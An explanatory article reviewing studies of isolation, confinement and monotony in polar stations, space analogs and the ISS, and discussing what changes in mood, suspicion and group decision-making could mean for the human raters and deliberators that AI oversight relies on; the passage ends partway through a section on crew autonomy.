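# How Isolation, Confinement, Monotony and Time Pressure Affect Human Judgment and Values, and What This Means for AI Oversight

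## What isolation studies measure, and where AI oversight relies on people

Isolation researchers study how people fare when they live for weeks or months away from their usual social contacts, alone or in a small group. Most of this research takes place in polar stations, the International Space Station, and sealed chambers or remote habitats that imitate space missions. The participants are usually also confined, meaning they cannot leave a limited space at will, and their lives are often monotonous, with little variation in surroundings, company or tasks. Space agencies support much of the work because they want to know how a crew would cope on the way to Mars.

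The findings may also bear on artificial intelligence. Developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people what they think of the systems' outputs, and some proposals would have an AI follow whatever a person would conclude after thinking at length in seclusion. The people giving these answers may be rested or tired, in company or alone, and have an hour for the task or a minute. If isolation changes how people think, an oversight scheme may collect answers that they would not give in ordinary life. How far isolation research can help with this problem depends first on what the researchers measured and on whom.

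### The research settings

Concordia is a French and Italian station on the high plateau of East Antarctica. Twelve to fifteen people spend the winter there, and nobody can reach them from mid-February to mid-November (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, 2026). Researchers call such a stay a winter-over, and at Concordia it lasts ten to fourteen months in all (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, 2026). Temperatures can fall to −80 °C, and the winter crew is on its own even in an emergency, according to *20 years in Antarctica* (2025) by the European Space Agency (ESA), which sends a doctor there every year to run experiments on the crew. The thin air at 3,200 metres complicates the study of isolation, because a chronic shortage of oxygen could plausibly affect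 mood and thinking by itself.

The German station Neumayer III is on a coastal ice shelf at sea level, so it avoids that complication. Its crews of nine train for four and a half months and then stay for fourteen months, according to *Reduced vagal modulations of heart rate during overwintering in Antarctica*. The station cannot be reached for almost nine of those months, and the sun does not rise for about sixty days. *Sex differences in stress and immune responses during confinement in Antarctica* reports that even phone and internet access depends on the weather.

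Other researchers create isolation in places they can control. An analog mission is a stay in a chamber or remote habitat on Earth that imitates the conditions of a space mission. The longest of the chamber studies, Mars-500, shut six men into 550 cubic metres of connected modules in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes delayed messages, limited food and water, staged emergencies and a mock landing in which three of the men went out onto a simulated Martian surface. The men were confined for the full 520 days, but they did not face the threat to life of a real space mission, and each could have left on any day, though none did.

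NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a chamber in Houston, is smaller and its missions are much shorter. NASA's *Want to Go on a Simulated Mission to the Moon?* describes four volunteers spending 45 days in a habitat of 650 square feet (about 60 square metres) with simulated communication delays. Early missions lasted only one or two weeks, so the length of isolation differs between HERA studies. The isolation is also incomplete. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* mentions regular contact with mission control and a private family call every week. *Impact of diet on human nutrition, immune response, gut microbiome, and cognition* reports that the organisers ended one mission on day 23 when Hurricane Harvey reached Texas, which left a gap in the study's data.

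HI-SEAS, a dome at 8,200 feet on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, is intermediate between a chamber and a polar station. Crews of six have lived there for four to twelve months, with a simulated twenty-minute message delay. Staff dropped off supplies quietly and at odd hours to avoid meeting the crew. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* gives the living space as 1,300 square feet, with thin walls and private quarters smaller than a walk-in closet. Crews at both HI-SEAS and HERA could still get help in an emergency, which Cantisani and colleagues regard as a reason to prefer Antarctica.

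Isolation on the International Space Station is real rather than simulated. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) uses data collected between 2013 and 2019 from twelve astronauts, who each stayed between 168 and 215 days. The station normally had a crew of six at the time. Some later missions have lasted almost a year. Crews face the hazards of spaceflight, but they have daily help from the ground and a way home. In January 2026, four crew members returned after a medical problem on board, according to *Crew-11 astronauts reflect on ISS medical evacuation and future of human spaceflight* (Scientific American, 2026).

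In this literature, "isolation" mostly means living in a small closed group rather than alone. A crew member at HI-SEAS, for example, is cut off from friends, family and strangers but lives with five people who are nearly impossible to get away from. A finding about such a group may therefore result as much from living closely with the same few people as from being separated from everyone else.

### How researchers measure change

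Researchers who study isolation usually ask the same people the same questions repeatedly. At Concordia, Cantisani and colleagues gave the crew questionnaires in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. To measure loneliness, they had each person rate twenty items, such as how often one lacks companionship, from 1 (never) to 4 (always), for a total of 20 to 80. Every week, the Mars-500 crew rated how well each of 37 adjectives described their mood at that moment. Sandal and Smith had astronauts rate how much they resembled people with various aims in life, once before launch, about every thirty days in orbit, and once after landing. The rating after landing is needed to tell temporary changes from those that outlast the mission.

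Timed tests do not depend on what people are willing to admit. In the three-minute reaction test that Basner and colleagues used in Mars-500, crew members watched a red box on a screen and pressed a button as soon as a yellow counter appeared in it, at random intervals of two to five seconds. Slow or missing responses count as lapses and early ones as false starts. Practice hardly improves the score, which is a large advantage when people take the test repeatedly over seventeen months. But the test measures only alertness, and the researchers note that other kinds of mental performance may have changed undetected.

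Sensors require no answers at all. The Concordia crew wore small devices on the chest that registered anyone face to face within about a metre and a half, but people sometimes took them off. The crew's devices registered no contact on roughly 40 per cent of person-days, compared with about 10 per cent for identical devices fixed to the walls. The station's ESA doctor noticed that some crew members deliberately removed theirs when they were also withdrawing from company, so the data may be missing when they would be most informative. In the other Concordia study, Basner and colleagues had to leave out four of 25 people because they had worn their wrist devices too little or had stopped wearing them. Participation at Concordia is voluntary and unpaid, and each research project gets about fifteen minutes of a person's week.

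Nearly all of this work shares three weaknesses, and the most obvious is small samples. In Mars-500, the six crew members' average score on a depression questionnaire was 2.2 out of 100. One man averaged 12.1, and three of the others reported no symptoms in any of the 74 weekly rounds. Without the first man's scores, the average drops to about 0.2. He may not have been more depressed than the others, only more willing to report symptoms. Before the mission he had scored lowest of the six on a scale that measures how far people present themselves in a flattering light, and Basner and colleagues concede that others may have had symptoms and not reported them.

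Larger crews help less than one might expect, because twelve people who share a kitchen and the same quarrels are not twelve independent cases. Cantisani and colleagues call their own study a single case at the group level. The obvious remedy is to pool missions, as *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) did for 121 people in 40 teams, using one standard set of measures. The pooled data are a great improvement, but they combine 45-day simulations with stays of up to 350 days in orbit.

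Volunteers for space isolation studies are carefully selected. Applicants to HERA need strong technical skills and a master's degree in a scientific or technical field (or equivalent experience), must be between 30 and 55, and have to pass a physical and psychological assessment. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, describes the volunteers in space studies as mostly healthy, highly educated men with previous training, who accept confinement as part of their profession. Ordinary people might do worse, but studies of such volunteers cannot show whether they would. Selection may also hide small impairments. In *Beyond the lab coat*, Van Puyvelde, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) warn that standard mental tests may be too insensitive to detect them in people who perform far above average.

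The same review notes that control groups, meaning similar people who take the same tests on the same dates while living at home, have become common only in recent studies. Without them, researchers cannot easily tell whether a change in scores over a winter came from isolation, darkness, workload or taking the same test for the tenth time. Practice can completely hide a decline. One team had its astronauts do thirty practice sessions over eight months before launch to remove the learning effect, but performance that stable may no longer respond to the environment either. Baseline scores can also mislead, because people about to leave for a year are often under strain, and a poor score before departure makes later ones look like an improvement. Van Puyvelde and colleagues suspect that this explains some reports of astronauts who got sharper in space. NASA's comparison of an astronaut in orbit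 with his identical twin on the ground is one of the few clean solutions, but it cannot be repeated at will.

### The people behind AI oversight

A rater is a person whom a company or research group pays to judge AI outputs. Usually, the rater reads a request and two answers from a language model, then picks the better answer. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and through it a rater's choice continues to affect the system after the rating work is finished. Developers can't tell from the choice alone what the rater state was, meaning the person's mood, attention and tiredness at the time, as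 distinct from lasting traits. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, point to the limits of human thinking under time pressure as one source of errors that training then builds into the AI.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In one method, an AI critic points out flaws for a person to consider. In another, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which has the better case. The person still has a role, though a smaller one, and the help can change how they judge. Shi and colleagues had 416 raters work through 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Panels of three raters without help were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent, but often on different questions, so a perfect referee choosing between them would have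 reached 78 per cent. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while panels shown three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop. The researchers recorded how confident each rater felt and how long each answer took, but neither measures how tired the rater was.

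Some proposals define an AI's goal as whatever a particular person, the deliberator, would conclude. The deliberator never actually does the thinking, so the AI would have to predict or simulate it. The designer specifies a real or imagined person with certain knowledge, certain tools and plenty of time, often in a quiet place where nobody can interfere. The seclusion is meant to keep out pressure and manipulation, but it also puts the deliberator in conditions something like those that isolation researchers study.

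### Mood, judgment and values

When someone "thinks differently" after months at a station, their mood, judgment or personal values may have changed. Judgment here means a person's answer to a question about what is true or what to do, and the reasoning behind it. Personal values are broad goals that a person ranks by importance, such as status or care for others.

A father is eleven hours into the drive home from a holiday, with his children asleep in the back. His mood is irritable, and he makes the bad judgment that he is fit to drive the last hour without a break. He still cares far more about getting the children home safely than about getting home early, so in that respect his values have not changed since the morning. A coffee and a good song might improve his mood without correcting his judgment. On another night he might be just as irritable and still have the sense to stop. His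 values would have changed only if arriving early had come to matter more to him than the children's safety, on other days as well as this one.

Each of these needs its own measure. A list of adjectives would detect the irritability, and a reaction test might detect the tiredness that led to his mistake, but neither would show what he cares about most. A reward model is trained only on the rater's judgments, so her low mood affects the training only if it changes which answer she picks. A change in her values is harder to detect, because it could leave her choices the same on questions with a correct answer but shift them consistently in one direction when she has to weigh something like honesty against kindness and there is no answer key to check her against.

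## Isolation and confinement: mood, loneliness and mistrust

Isolation is the loss of one's usual social contacts, and confinement is restriction to a limited space. They are easy to confuse at a polar station, where they occur together, but either can occur without the other. A shepherd who spends the summer alone on a mountain is isolated but can walk where he likes. A patient with a broken hip, on a busy ward with visitors every afternoon, is confined but hardly isolated.

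Isolation and confinement are circumstances, while loneliness is a feeling. Cantisani and colleagues define loneliness as the experience of a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. A person can therefore be isolated without feeling lonely, or feel lonely while living with others. Isolation also differs from some conditions that people often confuse with it. Chosen solitude is time alone that a person wants and can end. Social exclusion means that others reject or ignore someone, which can happen in a crowded office. Sensory deprivation is a severe reduction in what there is to see, hear and touch. A polar winter involves a little of this because of the darkness, but people at a station still have lamps, hot meals and one another.

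The definition of isolation as being cut off from one's usual contacts fits a hermit only if "usual" refers to his life before he withdrew. After thirty years in a hut, his only usual contact may be a man who brings flour twice a year, and nobody has cut him off from that man. Compared with his earlier life, the hermit is isolated by choice, but he is not confined, because he can leave whenever he wants.

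A prisoner is confined. How isolated she is depends on visits, letters and phone calls, but even in a crowded prison she has lost the company of nearly everyone she used to see. She did not choose this, and she may well also feel that society has excluded her.

A submarine crew at sea is as confined as the prisoner, but its isolation is harder to judge. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* reports that crews typically have 50 to 200 people, who stay out for three to six months in a space comparable to a cruise ship and can get away from each other. The six people at HI-SEAS lived in something like an apartment and could not. Sailors do lose touch with home, because security rules limit outgoing messages, particularly on ballistic missile patrols, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*.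 Submarines are therefore better evidence about confinement and missing one's family than about living in a small group.

The Mars-500 crew were volunteers who knew when their confinement would end. Strictly speaking, they were not confined, because each man could have asked to leave, whereas nobody can leave Concordia in July. But leaving would have damaged an experiment to which five other men were giving seventeen months of their lives. It is reasonable to call the crew confined as long as one remembers that they stayed because of the damage leaving would have done.

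Isolation may do much less harm when people choose it and know when it will end. In *Social isolation in space*, Riva, Rusconi and colleagues (2022) followed two architects who spent 61 days in a model Moon habitat in northern Greenland. Both men increasingly wanted social contact, but neither became more resigned (detached and helpless). According to the British Psychological Society's *Moon mission simulation explores how isolation affects astronauts’ wellbeing* (2022), the researchers attributed this to the men having gone willingly. They think astronauts, who also know when they are coming home, may be spared some of what prisoners and excluded people go through. That is plausible, but the study cannot test it because it followed only two volunteers and did not compare them with prisoners.

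### A winter at Concordia

Cantisani and colleagues followed one Concordia crew for ten months. The twelve participants were Italian or French, except for one from another ESA country, and nine were 40 or older. They wore the proximity sensors during the day for two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and filled in questionnaires at the end of each two-week period about how it had gone. Month 3 fell at the end of the summer season, and month 6 fell during continuous darkness.

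Two crew members left for medical reasons after the first round, and two newcomers replaced them. So at most ten people could have answered all four times, and the crew's membership differed slightly between months 1 and 9.

The researchers measured suspicion with a scale of 32 statements in two halves. One half covers "ideas of reference", which are thoughts that others are watching or talking about you, for example, that crew members are gossiping. The other covers "persecutory ideation", the belief that others mean you harm or annoy you on purpose. Scores on each half range from 16 (no such thoughts) to 80. The crew also rated their unity, conflicts and their own performance at work.

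| Measure (range) | Variance analysis, people with complete data | Growth model: average change per time step (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80) | rose, P = 0.03 | +2.42 (0.85 to 4.01) |
| Ideas of reference (16–80) | no significant change | +1.35 (0.07 to 3.11) |
| Persecutory ideation (16–80) | no significant change | +2.35 (0.33 to 4.52) |
| Cohesion (1–5) | fell, P < 0.001 | −0.42 (−0.59 to −0.27) |
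| Conflict (1–5) | rose, P = 0.01 | +0.35 (0.19 to 0.53) |
| Own performance (1–5) | fell, P = 0.03 | −0.24 (−0.48 to −0.07) |

The two analyses give the same result for everything except suspicion. The variance analysis tests whether the crew's average differs between rounds by more than people's scores normally vary. It doesn't use the order of the rounds, and it excludes anyone who missed one, which left nine people in the loneliness analysis. The growth model fits a straight line to each person's scores and tests whether the average line slopes up or down. Because it uses the order of the rounds and includes people who missed some, it is better at detecting a slow, steady rise. But it assumes that the change is roughly linear, some of its data come from people who were there for only part of the winter, and a dozen people are very few for such a model. For ideas of reference, the lower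 end of the interval is barely above zero.

Suspicion also seemed to jump between months 3 and 6 on the researchers' graphs, so they tested that change separately. Ideas of reference rose from an average of 18.5 to 22.4, with a reported P of 0.03, while persecutory ideation did not change significantly. The 0.03 is right only for a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. Choosing the jump that looks largest on a graph and testing that one also makes a false positive more likely.

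One person scored above 40 on both halves of the scale, which counts as severe paranoia. Cantisani and colleagues doubted that someone in that state could have functioned in such a close crew, so they repeated the test for months 3 to 6 without this person. The rise in ideas of reference was still significant. They don't describe doing the same for the growth model, where it would be at least as useful. If one person in a crew of twelve goes from 16 to 40, the crew's average rises by two points, about half the jump they found.

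This crew very probably became lonelier and less united over the winter. They probably also became somewhat more suspicious, but that result is much less certain, and the average suspicion score stayed near the bottom of the scale. The four rounds of questionnaires could also have missed short, acute episodes. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* warns that even monthly questionnaires can miss such episodes if they end before the next one.

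### Why more contact went with more suspicion

In rounds when the sensors recorded more face-to-face contact than usual for a crew member, that person also tended to report more suspicion and conflict, and less cohesion, than usual. These correlations compare people with their own averages, so they do not show that sociable people are more suspicious than shy ones.

Cantisani and colleagues offer several explanations. The sensors recorded arguments and friendly conversations in the same way, so some of the extra contact may have been quarrelling. Lonely or mistrustful people may look for company and not get what they need from it. Suspicious people also tend to want more space around them, which a small station cannot provide. Someone who deals with everybody may get caught between factions, and in this crew the French and the Italians increasingly kept to their own groups, most clearly in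 month 9. Work may also play a part, since the sensors could not distinguish working together from socialising.

The researchers suspect that the strain came from being confined together for so long rather than from isolation itself. But everyone at Concordia was both isolated and confined, so the data cannot separate the two effects.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether contact rose or fell over the winter. According to the results section, daily contact fell between the first and last rounds, but according to the discussion, it tended to increase. If contact rose, then contact and suspicion both increased over time, and that may be the only reason they are correlated. If contact fell while suspicion rose, the passage of time would push the correlation in a negative direction, so a positive correlation would be harder to attribute to time. The fall is better supported because it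 rests on a statistical test of the daily data, though some of it may be due to people taking their sensors off.

Earlier crews at the same station also drifted apart. Basner and colleagues analysed data from 21 people who wintered there in 2015 and 2016, and found that both crews spent less time together in the second half. They use time together as a stand-in for cohesion and regard a person's withdrawal as a possible warning sign, but they also suggest that time alone may help people cope. Their own data do not settle it. The ESA doctor rated how good each crew member was to live with, and the people who spent more time with others got slightly better ratings in one year and worse ones in the other. The amount of contact is evidently a poor guide to how well people get on. (Their wrist devices could also detect each other from ten to twenty metres away indoors, so "together" sometimes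 meant in the next room.)

### Six men, 520 days

In Mars-500, the average mood of the crew hardly changed. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) compared the crew's scores for overall mood disturbance, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, across the four quarters of the mission. The average was 9.7 in the first quarter and between 10.6 and 10.7 in each of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feelings of confusion and of being unwell increased from low levels in the second half.

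The differences between the men were far larger. The men's average mood disturbance over the whole mission ranged from 5.0 to 19.6, and their vigour from 22 to 77. The man with the worst mood also reported nearly all of the crew's depressive symptoms. A second man had increasing trouble falling asleep. He averaged 6.5 hours a night, rated himself the most tired of the six, and made most of the crew's lapses on the reaction test. These two men reported 85 per cent of all conflicts.

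Two others had no such complaints, but they stopped sleeping on a normal daily schedule. One lived on a day of almost exactly 25 hours, so his bedtime moved about an hour later each day, and the other began napping in the daytime. For a fifth of the mission, one or other of them was asleep while the rest of the crew were awake, or awake while the rest were asleep. The last two men showed no disturbance of any kind in seventeen months. When the researchers asked the crew afterwards whom they had talked to most, they named these two most often.

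The men reported conflicts with mission control 41 times and conflicts with each other only 8 times, with a peak around the mock landing on Mars. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more independence might reduce such friction. The men may also have been more willing to report conflicts with mission control than with crewmates they still had to live with.

On average, 55 per cent of the variation in the men's answers about themselves came from lasting differences between them. The researchers think the men reacted differently to confinement, and that these reactions appeared early and persisted. They may be right, but the weekly questionnaires began with the mission. Without scores from ordinary life, we can't tell whether a gloomy man was reacting to confinement or was usually gloomy.

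A different team had the same crew rate pictures of things like snakes, accidents and babies, from very unpleasant to very pleasant, in eight sessions spread over the mission (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2014, *During the Long Way to Mars*). The men tended to rate new unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant later in the mission. On days 366 and 421, their ratings no longer clearly separated the unpleasant pictures from the pleasant ones. Five of the six men showed the change, but it did not appear with pictures they saw in every session.

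Wang and colleagues interpret this as a positive bias, perhaps a kind of self-defence. Their correlations suggest a more general dulling, because worse mood went with milder ratings of unpleasant pictures and lower ratings of pleasant ones. For anyone who relies on people's ratings, this is a more direct warning than a mood score. However, it comes from six men, and the correlations may partly reflect differences between them rather than how long they had been confined.

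### The third-quarter dip

Researchers have long debated whether there is a typical low point in a long stay. According to the "third-quarter phenomenon", negative mood peaks about three quarters of the way through, however long the stay is, and then lifts as the end approaches. The usual explanation is that people reach the middle, realise they have just as long still to go, and lose heart. Hawkes and Norris (2017), in *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel*, called the third-quarter phenomenon the dominant model of how a stay in Antarctica affects people, but they considered the support for it equivocal, so they set out to pool 21 studies with 1,826 participants.

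Two teams studied the same six men in Mars-500 and came to different conclusions about the third-quarter effect. Basner and colleagues used weekly questionnaires and found no such effect in any of their measures. Wang and colleagues described a pattern "similar to the third-quarter phenomenon". Mood in their data was worst on day 366, which is in the third quarter, but the change over time was not statistically significant and they had only two sessions in each quarter, so the weekly data deserve more weight.

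Some of the evidence cited for the third-quarter phenomenon shows a different pattern. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* followed Chinese sailors on a long voyage. In more than 70 per cent of them, symptoms rose during the first half and fell during the second. The paper calls this the third-quarter phenomenon, but if symptoms start falling at the halfway point, people begin to feel better in the third quarter. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a review, uses the name for any worsening of mood after the midpoint, with no recovery required. With definitions this loose, almost any trouble in the middle or later part of a mission can count as support.

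At HI-SEAS, things did get harder after the midpoint. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* combined questionnaires with hormone samples and sleep and activity data from 18 people. It found no recovery at the end, when the crews still felt stressed and kept increasingly separate hours. The timing also fits the theory poorly. Physical activity was low at around six months in both an eight-month mission and the twelve-month one. That is three quarters of the way through the shorter mission but only halfway through the longer one, so the number of months may have mattered more than the fraction of the mission completed. For each measure, the researchers classed a person's readings as high or low relative to that person's other readings, so even someone who was happy throughout would have some "stressed" weeks. This method can show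 when people were at their worst but not how bad it was.

At Concordia, in Antarctica, the sixth month of a ten-month stay falls in both the third quarter and the middle of the polar night. If mood drops then, the cause may be weeks without sun rather than the stage of the stay. Chamber studies avoid this problem, and the best chamber data show no third-quarter dip in mood.

*Human social isolation and stress* calls the effect "still controversial" and mentions that it may occur only when people know how long their ordeal will last. That would make sense, since people who don't know when a stay will end can't lose heart at its halfway point. For now, there is no good reason to expect a slump at a particular point in a stay. It is safer to expect that some people will struggle, and at different times.

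### People who cope well

Most of this research looks for harm, so it can make the effects seem worse than they are. Astronauts have had periods of low mood and anxiety, but *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports that behavioural problems are relatively rare on missions of up to six months and that nobody has yet reported a behavioural emergency in flight. It also lists things that can do people good, such as meaningful work, supporting others, and seeing the Earth from orbit. But these astronauts are carefully selected and receive care packages and private talks with psychologists, and NASA expects the risk to grow on longer and more distant missions. Antarctic crews seem to do worse. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* reports that a substantial minority of people who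 winter there have clinically significant mood disturbances.

A low score may also be a sign of coping. In *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) found that over the winter of an earlier year at Concordia, positive mood declined and people made less active effort to cope, but negative mood did not increase. They suggest that the crew had gone into a kind of hibernation to save energy until conditions improved. If so, a questionnaire that measures only enthusiasm would count a sensible adjustment as a decline. But someone who has quietly given up could have the same scores, so the idea should be tested by checking whether people who "hibernate" do better afterwards than people who don't.

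Exercise may help too. In *Exercise in Isolation*, inactive people gradually lost motivation and felt physically worse over the winter, while people who exercised a lot did not. People chose whether to exercise, so the active ones may have been hardier to begin with. The two groups reported similar moods at the start, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Groups can also grow closer. *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience*, an interview study of a Bulgarian team in Antarctica, describes sub-groups that merged into one community. The team had shared rituals and a leader whom members found approachable. Members had hoped for good teamwork and personal growth, and by their own account they got both. Almost the reverse happened between the French and the Italians at Concordia. But the Bulgarians were there for a summer campaign, and people tend to look back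 generously on a successful trip.

*Team Effectiveness and Person-Environment Adaptation in an Analog Lunar Habitat* (Kjærgaard, Leon and Chterev, 2022) reports on two architects who lived for eight weeks in a habitat in Greenland and filled in a form every week. They had designed the habitat and helped to build it, and its main room had a floor area of 3.6 square metres. The two men constantly disagreed about practical decisions. In week 4, one of them got angry because the other was not excited enough about filming the expedition. He shut himself in the airlock for ten minutes to calm down, after which they talked again and apologised. Both men's moods dipped that week. They then held a party for two, which one of them said had "rebooted" their camaraderie.

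One man reported feeling close to his companion in seven of the eight weeks, and the other did in all eight. The man who always felt close also reported loneliness or homesickness in five of the weeks, while his companion never did. The lonely man complained of too little privacy in five weeks as well. One might expect both complaints when isolation is combined with confinement.

After the mission, both men scored higher on a resilience questionnaire, one rising from 67 to 75 and the other from 74 to 83. The average in a large community sample was 73. The increases may reflect the fact that they had just completed a project of their own after years of work. Both also believed less strongly than before that they controlled what happened in their lives. The man who had lost his temper rated the team lower on all eight scales of a teamwork questionnaire than he had before they left, but he also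 told the researchers that every argument had brought them closer.

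## Joint decisions in crews cut off from outside

To measure a crew's judgment rather than its mood, researchers need problems with a known best answer. For groups, they often use a hidden-profile task, in which each member holds some facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

Suppose three sisters have to choose between two care homes for their father. All three know that Oakfield is cheap, is close by and has a garden, and that the Limes has a large room free. Each sister also knows one good thing about the Limes that the others don't. Ruth had an excellent lunch there, Ellen heard from a nurse that the staff stay for years, and Joan knows that their father's old chess partner has just moved in. If every fact counts equally, each sister starts out preferring Oakfield by three points to two, even though together they know four points in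 favour of the Limes.

If the sisters voted, they would all choose Oakfield, which is the wrong choice. Talking may not help either, because they can easily spend the conversation agreeing about the garden. If only Ruth shares her fact, Ellen and Joan each count three points for Oakfield and three for the Limes, and Ruth still prefers Oakfield. All three sisters will prefer the Limes only after each has shared her fact. People who review an AI system could make the same mistake if each has checked a different part of it and they decide by voting.

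Most groups are bad at combining facts held by different members, even when they aren't isolated. DeChurch, Gokhman and colleagues (2019), in *Deciding on Mars*, cite earlier findings that groups talk more about what everyone already knows, and that they are eight times less likely to find the best option when members hold separate facts. Nicholson (2019), in a doctoral thesis on such "hidden-profile" tasks, notes that many attempts to improve groups' performance have had little success. An isolated crew may therefore fail one of these tasks for reasons other than isolation.

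### Six crews in Houston

DeChurch and colleagues gave five of these tasks to six crews of four, who each spent 45 days in HERA, NASA's chamber in Houston. In one task, the crew had to work out which of three asteroids most endangered the Earth. In another, they chose a planet to explore as a possible colony. Each option came with 29 or 30 pieces of information. The researchers gave 18 to everyone and divided the rest evenly among the four members. The important facts among those they divided either counted against the worst option, which most members would favour at first, or supported the best one.

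The researchers had tested the tasks on 3,184 people online. They wanted more than 67 per cent to choose wrongly when given only one crew member's information, and more than 67 per cent to choose correctly when given all of it. A crew that shared everything it knew could therefore still choose wrongly.

Each crew did one task four days before the mission and the others on days 6, 14, 20 and 34. Members first read their information alone, then discussed it and had to agree on a choice. Two crews chose correctly three times out of five, three crews twice, and one crew once. In total, 13 of the 30 decisions were correct, while picking at random would have produced about ten. Five of the six crews were right on day 14, but only one was right on day 34, fewer than before the mission.

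Sharing of separate facts followed a similar course. It peaked on day 14, and on day 34 five of the six crews shared less than they had in the previous test. The researchers measured this by showing each member a list of facts after the discussion and asking which ones had come up, so the score would be lower if someone mentioned a fact and the others forgot it. Over all the tests, the score was 64 per cent for facts against the worst option and 56 per cent for facts in favour of the best, so crews were somewhat better at identifying faults than merits.

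For four of the crews, the researchers altered two tasks so that members would disagree from the start. Two people's information favoured the worst option, one person's the middle option and one person's the best. Crews were 40 per cent less likely to choose correctly in this version, even though one member began with the right answer. They brought up more facts against the worst option, but no more in favour of the best. DeChurch and colleagues suspect the discussions became competitive.

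### Other explanations for the decline

The drop from five correct crews to one is based on only twelve decisions, and DeChurch and colleagues report no significance test. An exact test that treats the decisions as independent gives a P of about 0.08. Even this overstates the evidence for a drop, because it compares the best day with the worst.

The crews were probably not poor teams to begin with. Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch (2023), in *Zooming in and Zoning out*, gave 175 student teams half an hour to choose among three planets in a hidden-profile task. Of the teams that met in person before the pandemic, 18 out of 60 chose correctly, compared with 8 out of 96 over Zoom and 3 out of 19 in masks. The Zoom teams were also living through the pandemic, so the video link may not be the only reason for their low score. The HERA crews' overall record of 43 per cent is higher than the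 30 per cent of student teams that met normally. Even on day 34, one more correct crew would have brought them level with those students.

Practice may explain the improvement up to day 14, as DeChurch and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't explain the decline on day 34, when the crews had had the most practice. If anything, practice would have made the measured decline smaller. But repetition can also make people careless, and some crew members may have stopped trying very hard by the fifth puzzle of the same kind.

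The puzzle on day 34 may have been harder. DeChurch and colleagues designed the five tasks to be equivalent, but they do not mention varying their order between crews. If every crew had the same task on day 34, the effect of the day cannot be separated from the effect of the task. They also do not report when the crews did the two altered tasks. If those came late in the mission, they could account for some of the errors.

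Tiredness is another possible cause. The study drew its crews from two series of HERA missions, and *Impact of diet on human nutrition, immune response, gut microbiome, and cognition* lists sleep deprivation among the stresses in one of them. Delayed messages are a less likely cause, because the delay between the crew and mission control was longest on days 20 to 24, at five minutes, and had ended before day 34.

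DeChurch and colleagues suggest that the third-quarter effect may have played a part. Day 34 of 45 is just past the three-quarter mark, but the crews weren't tested again later, so the results can't distinguish a temporary dip from a continuing decline. The fall in sharing makes a real decline more believable, though it was measured on the same day and in the same task as the wrong answers. The study had no control group, which would have settled most of these questions.

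### Practised tasks and new ideas

Other work in HERA suggests that time in the habitat affects some kinds of teamwork differently from others. *In a world of their own...Team cognition in long-term cohabitating teams* (Plummer, 2019) followed nine crews on missions of 30 or 45 days. In one task, two crew members steered a simulated vehicle to an asteroid and guided the other two as they collected rocks. In another, the crew thought of as many uses as they could for an object and were scored on the number, variety and originality of their ideas. In a third, they ranked fifteen items by how useful they would be for survival.

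The crews flew to the asteroid 18 or 23 times and improved. Plummer also measured how much members agreed about how the team worked together, and whether they named the same challenges for the day. Crews that agreed more tended to do better on the asteroid task, though the benefit of agreeing about teamwork was no longer clear when the analysis allowed its size to vary between crews. In the creative task, agreement was associated with lower scores. Each additional standard deviation of agreement went with a score 0.36 standard deviations lower for teamwork and 0.49 lower for challenges.

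The data are correlations, so they don't show that coming to think alike made four-person crews coordinate smoothly and have fewer original ideas, though that is plausible. All four members may instead name the same challenge because something has gone badly wrong that week, which would also leave them with less patience for thinking up uses for a brick. Plummer considers a similar explanation for the survival task, where crews did worse when agreement about challenges had been rising.

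Kellogg Insight's *Houston, We Have a Solution* (2025) reports a broader finding by DeChurch and her colleague Noshir Contractor, based on a dozen simulated missions in Houston and Moscow between 2016 and 2020. They found that crews get better at the tasks they trained for, such as repairs, and worse at creative work and at understanding unfamiliar problems. This fits the decline in the hidden-profile tasks. However, the task at which Plummer's crews improved was also the one they repeated most, and its content changed little, while each creative test used a new object. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the contrast, but it would not explain why creative scores fell, since a lack of practice would only keep them from rising.

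Crews do not always coordinate better over time. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* compares five crews from older chamber studies on a computer task that required the whole crew to act together quickly. Three stayed about as efficient as they had been, one declined steadily, and one got much worse early on and then recovered. The review links the two declines to conflict and unclear roles.

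### Delayed messages and independent crews

A message between Earth and Mars would take 3 to 22 minutes each way. If a crew asked mission control whether to close a valve, the answer could arrive 45 minutes later, after the situation had changed. Such a crew needs autonomy, which means being able and allowed to decide without waiting for mission control.
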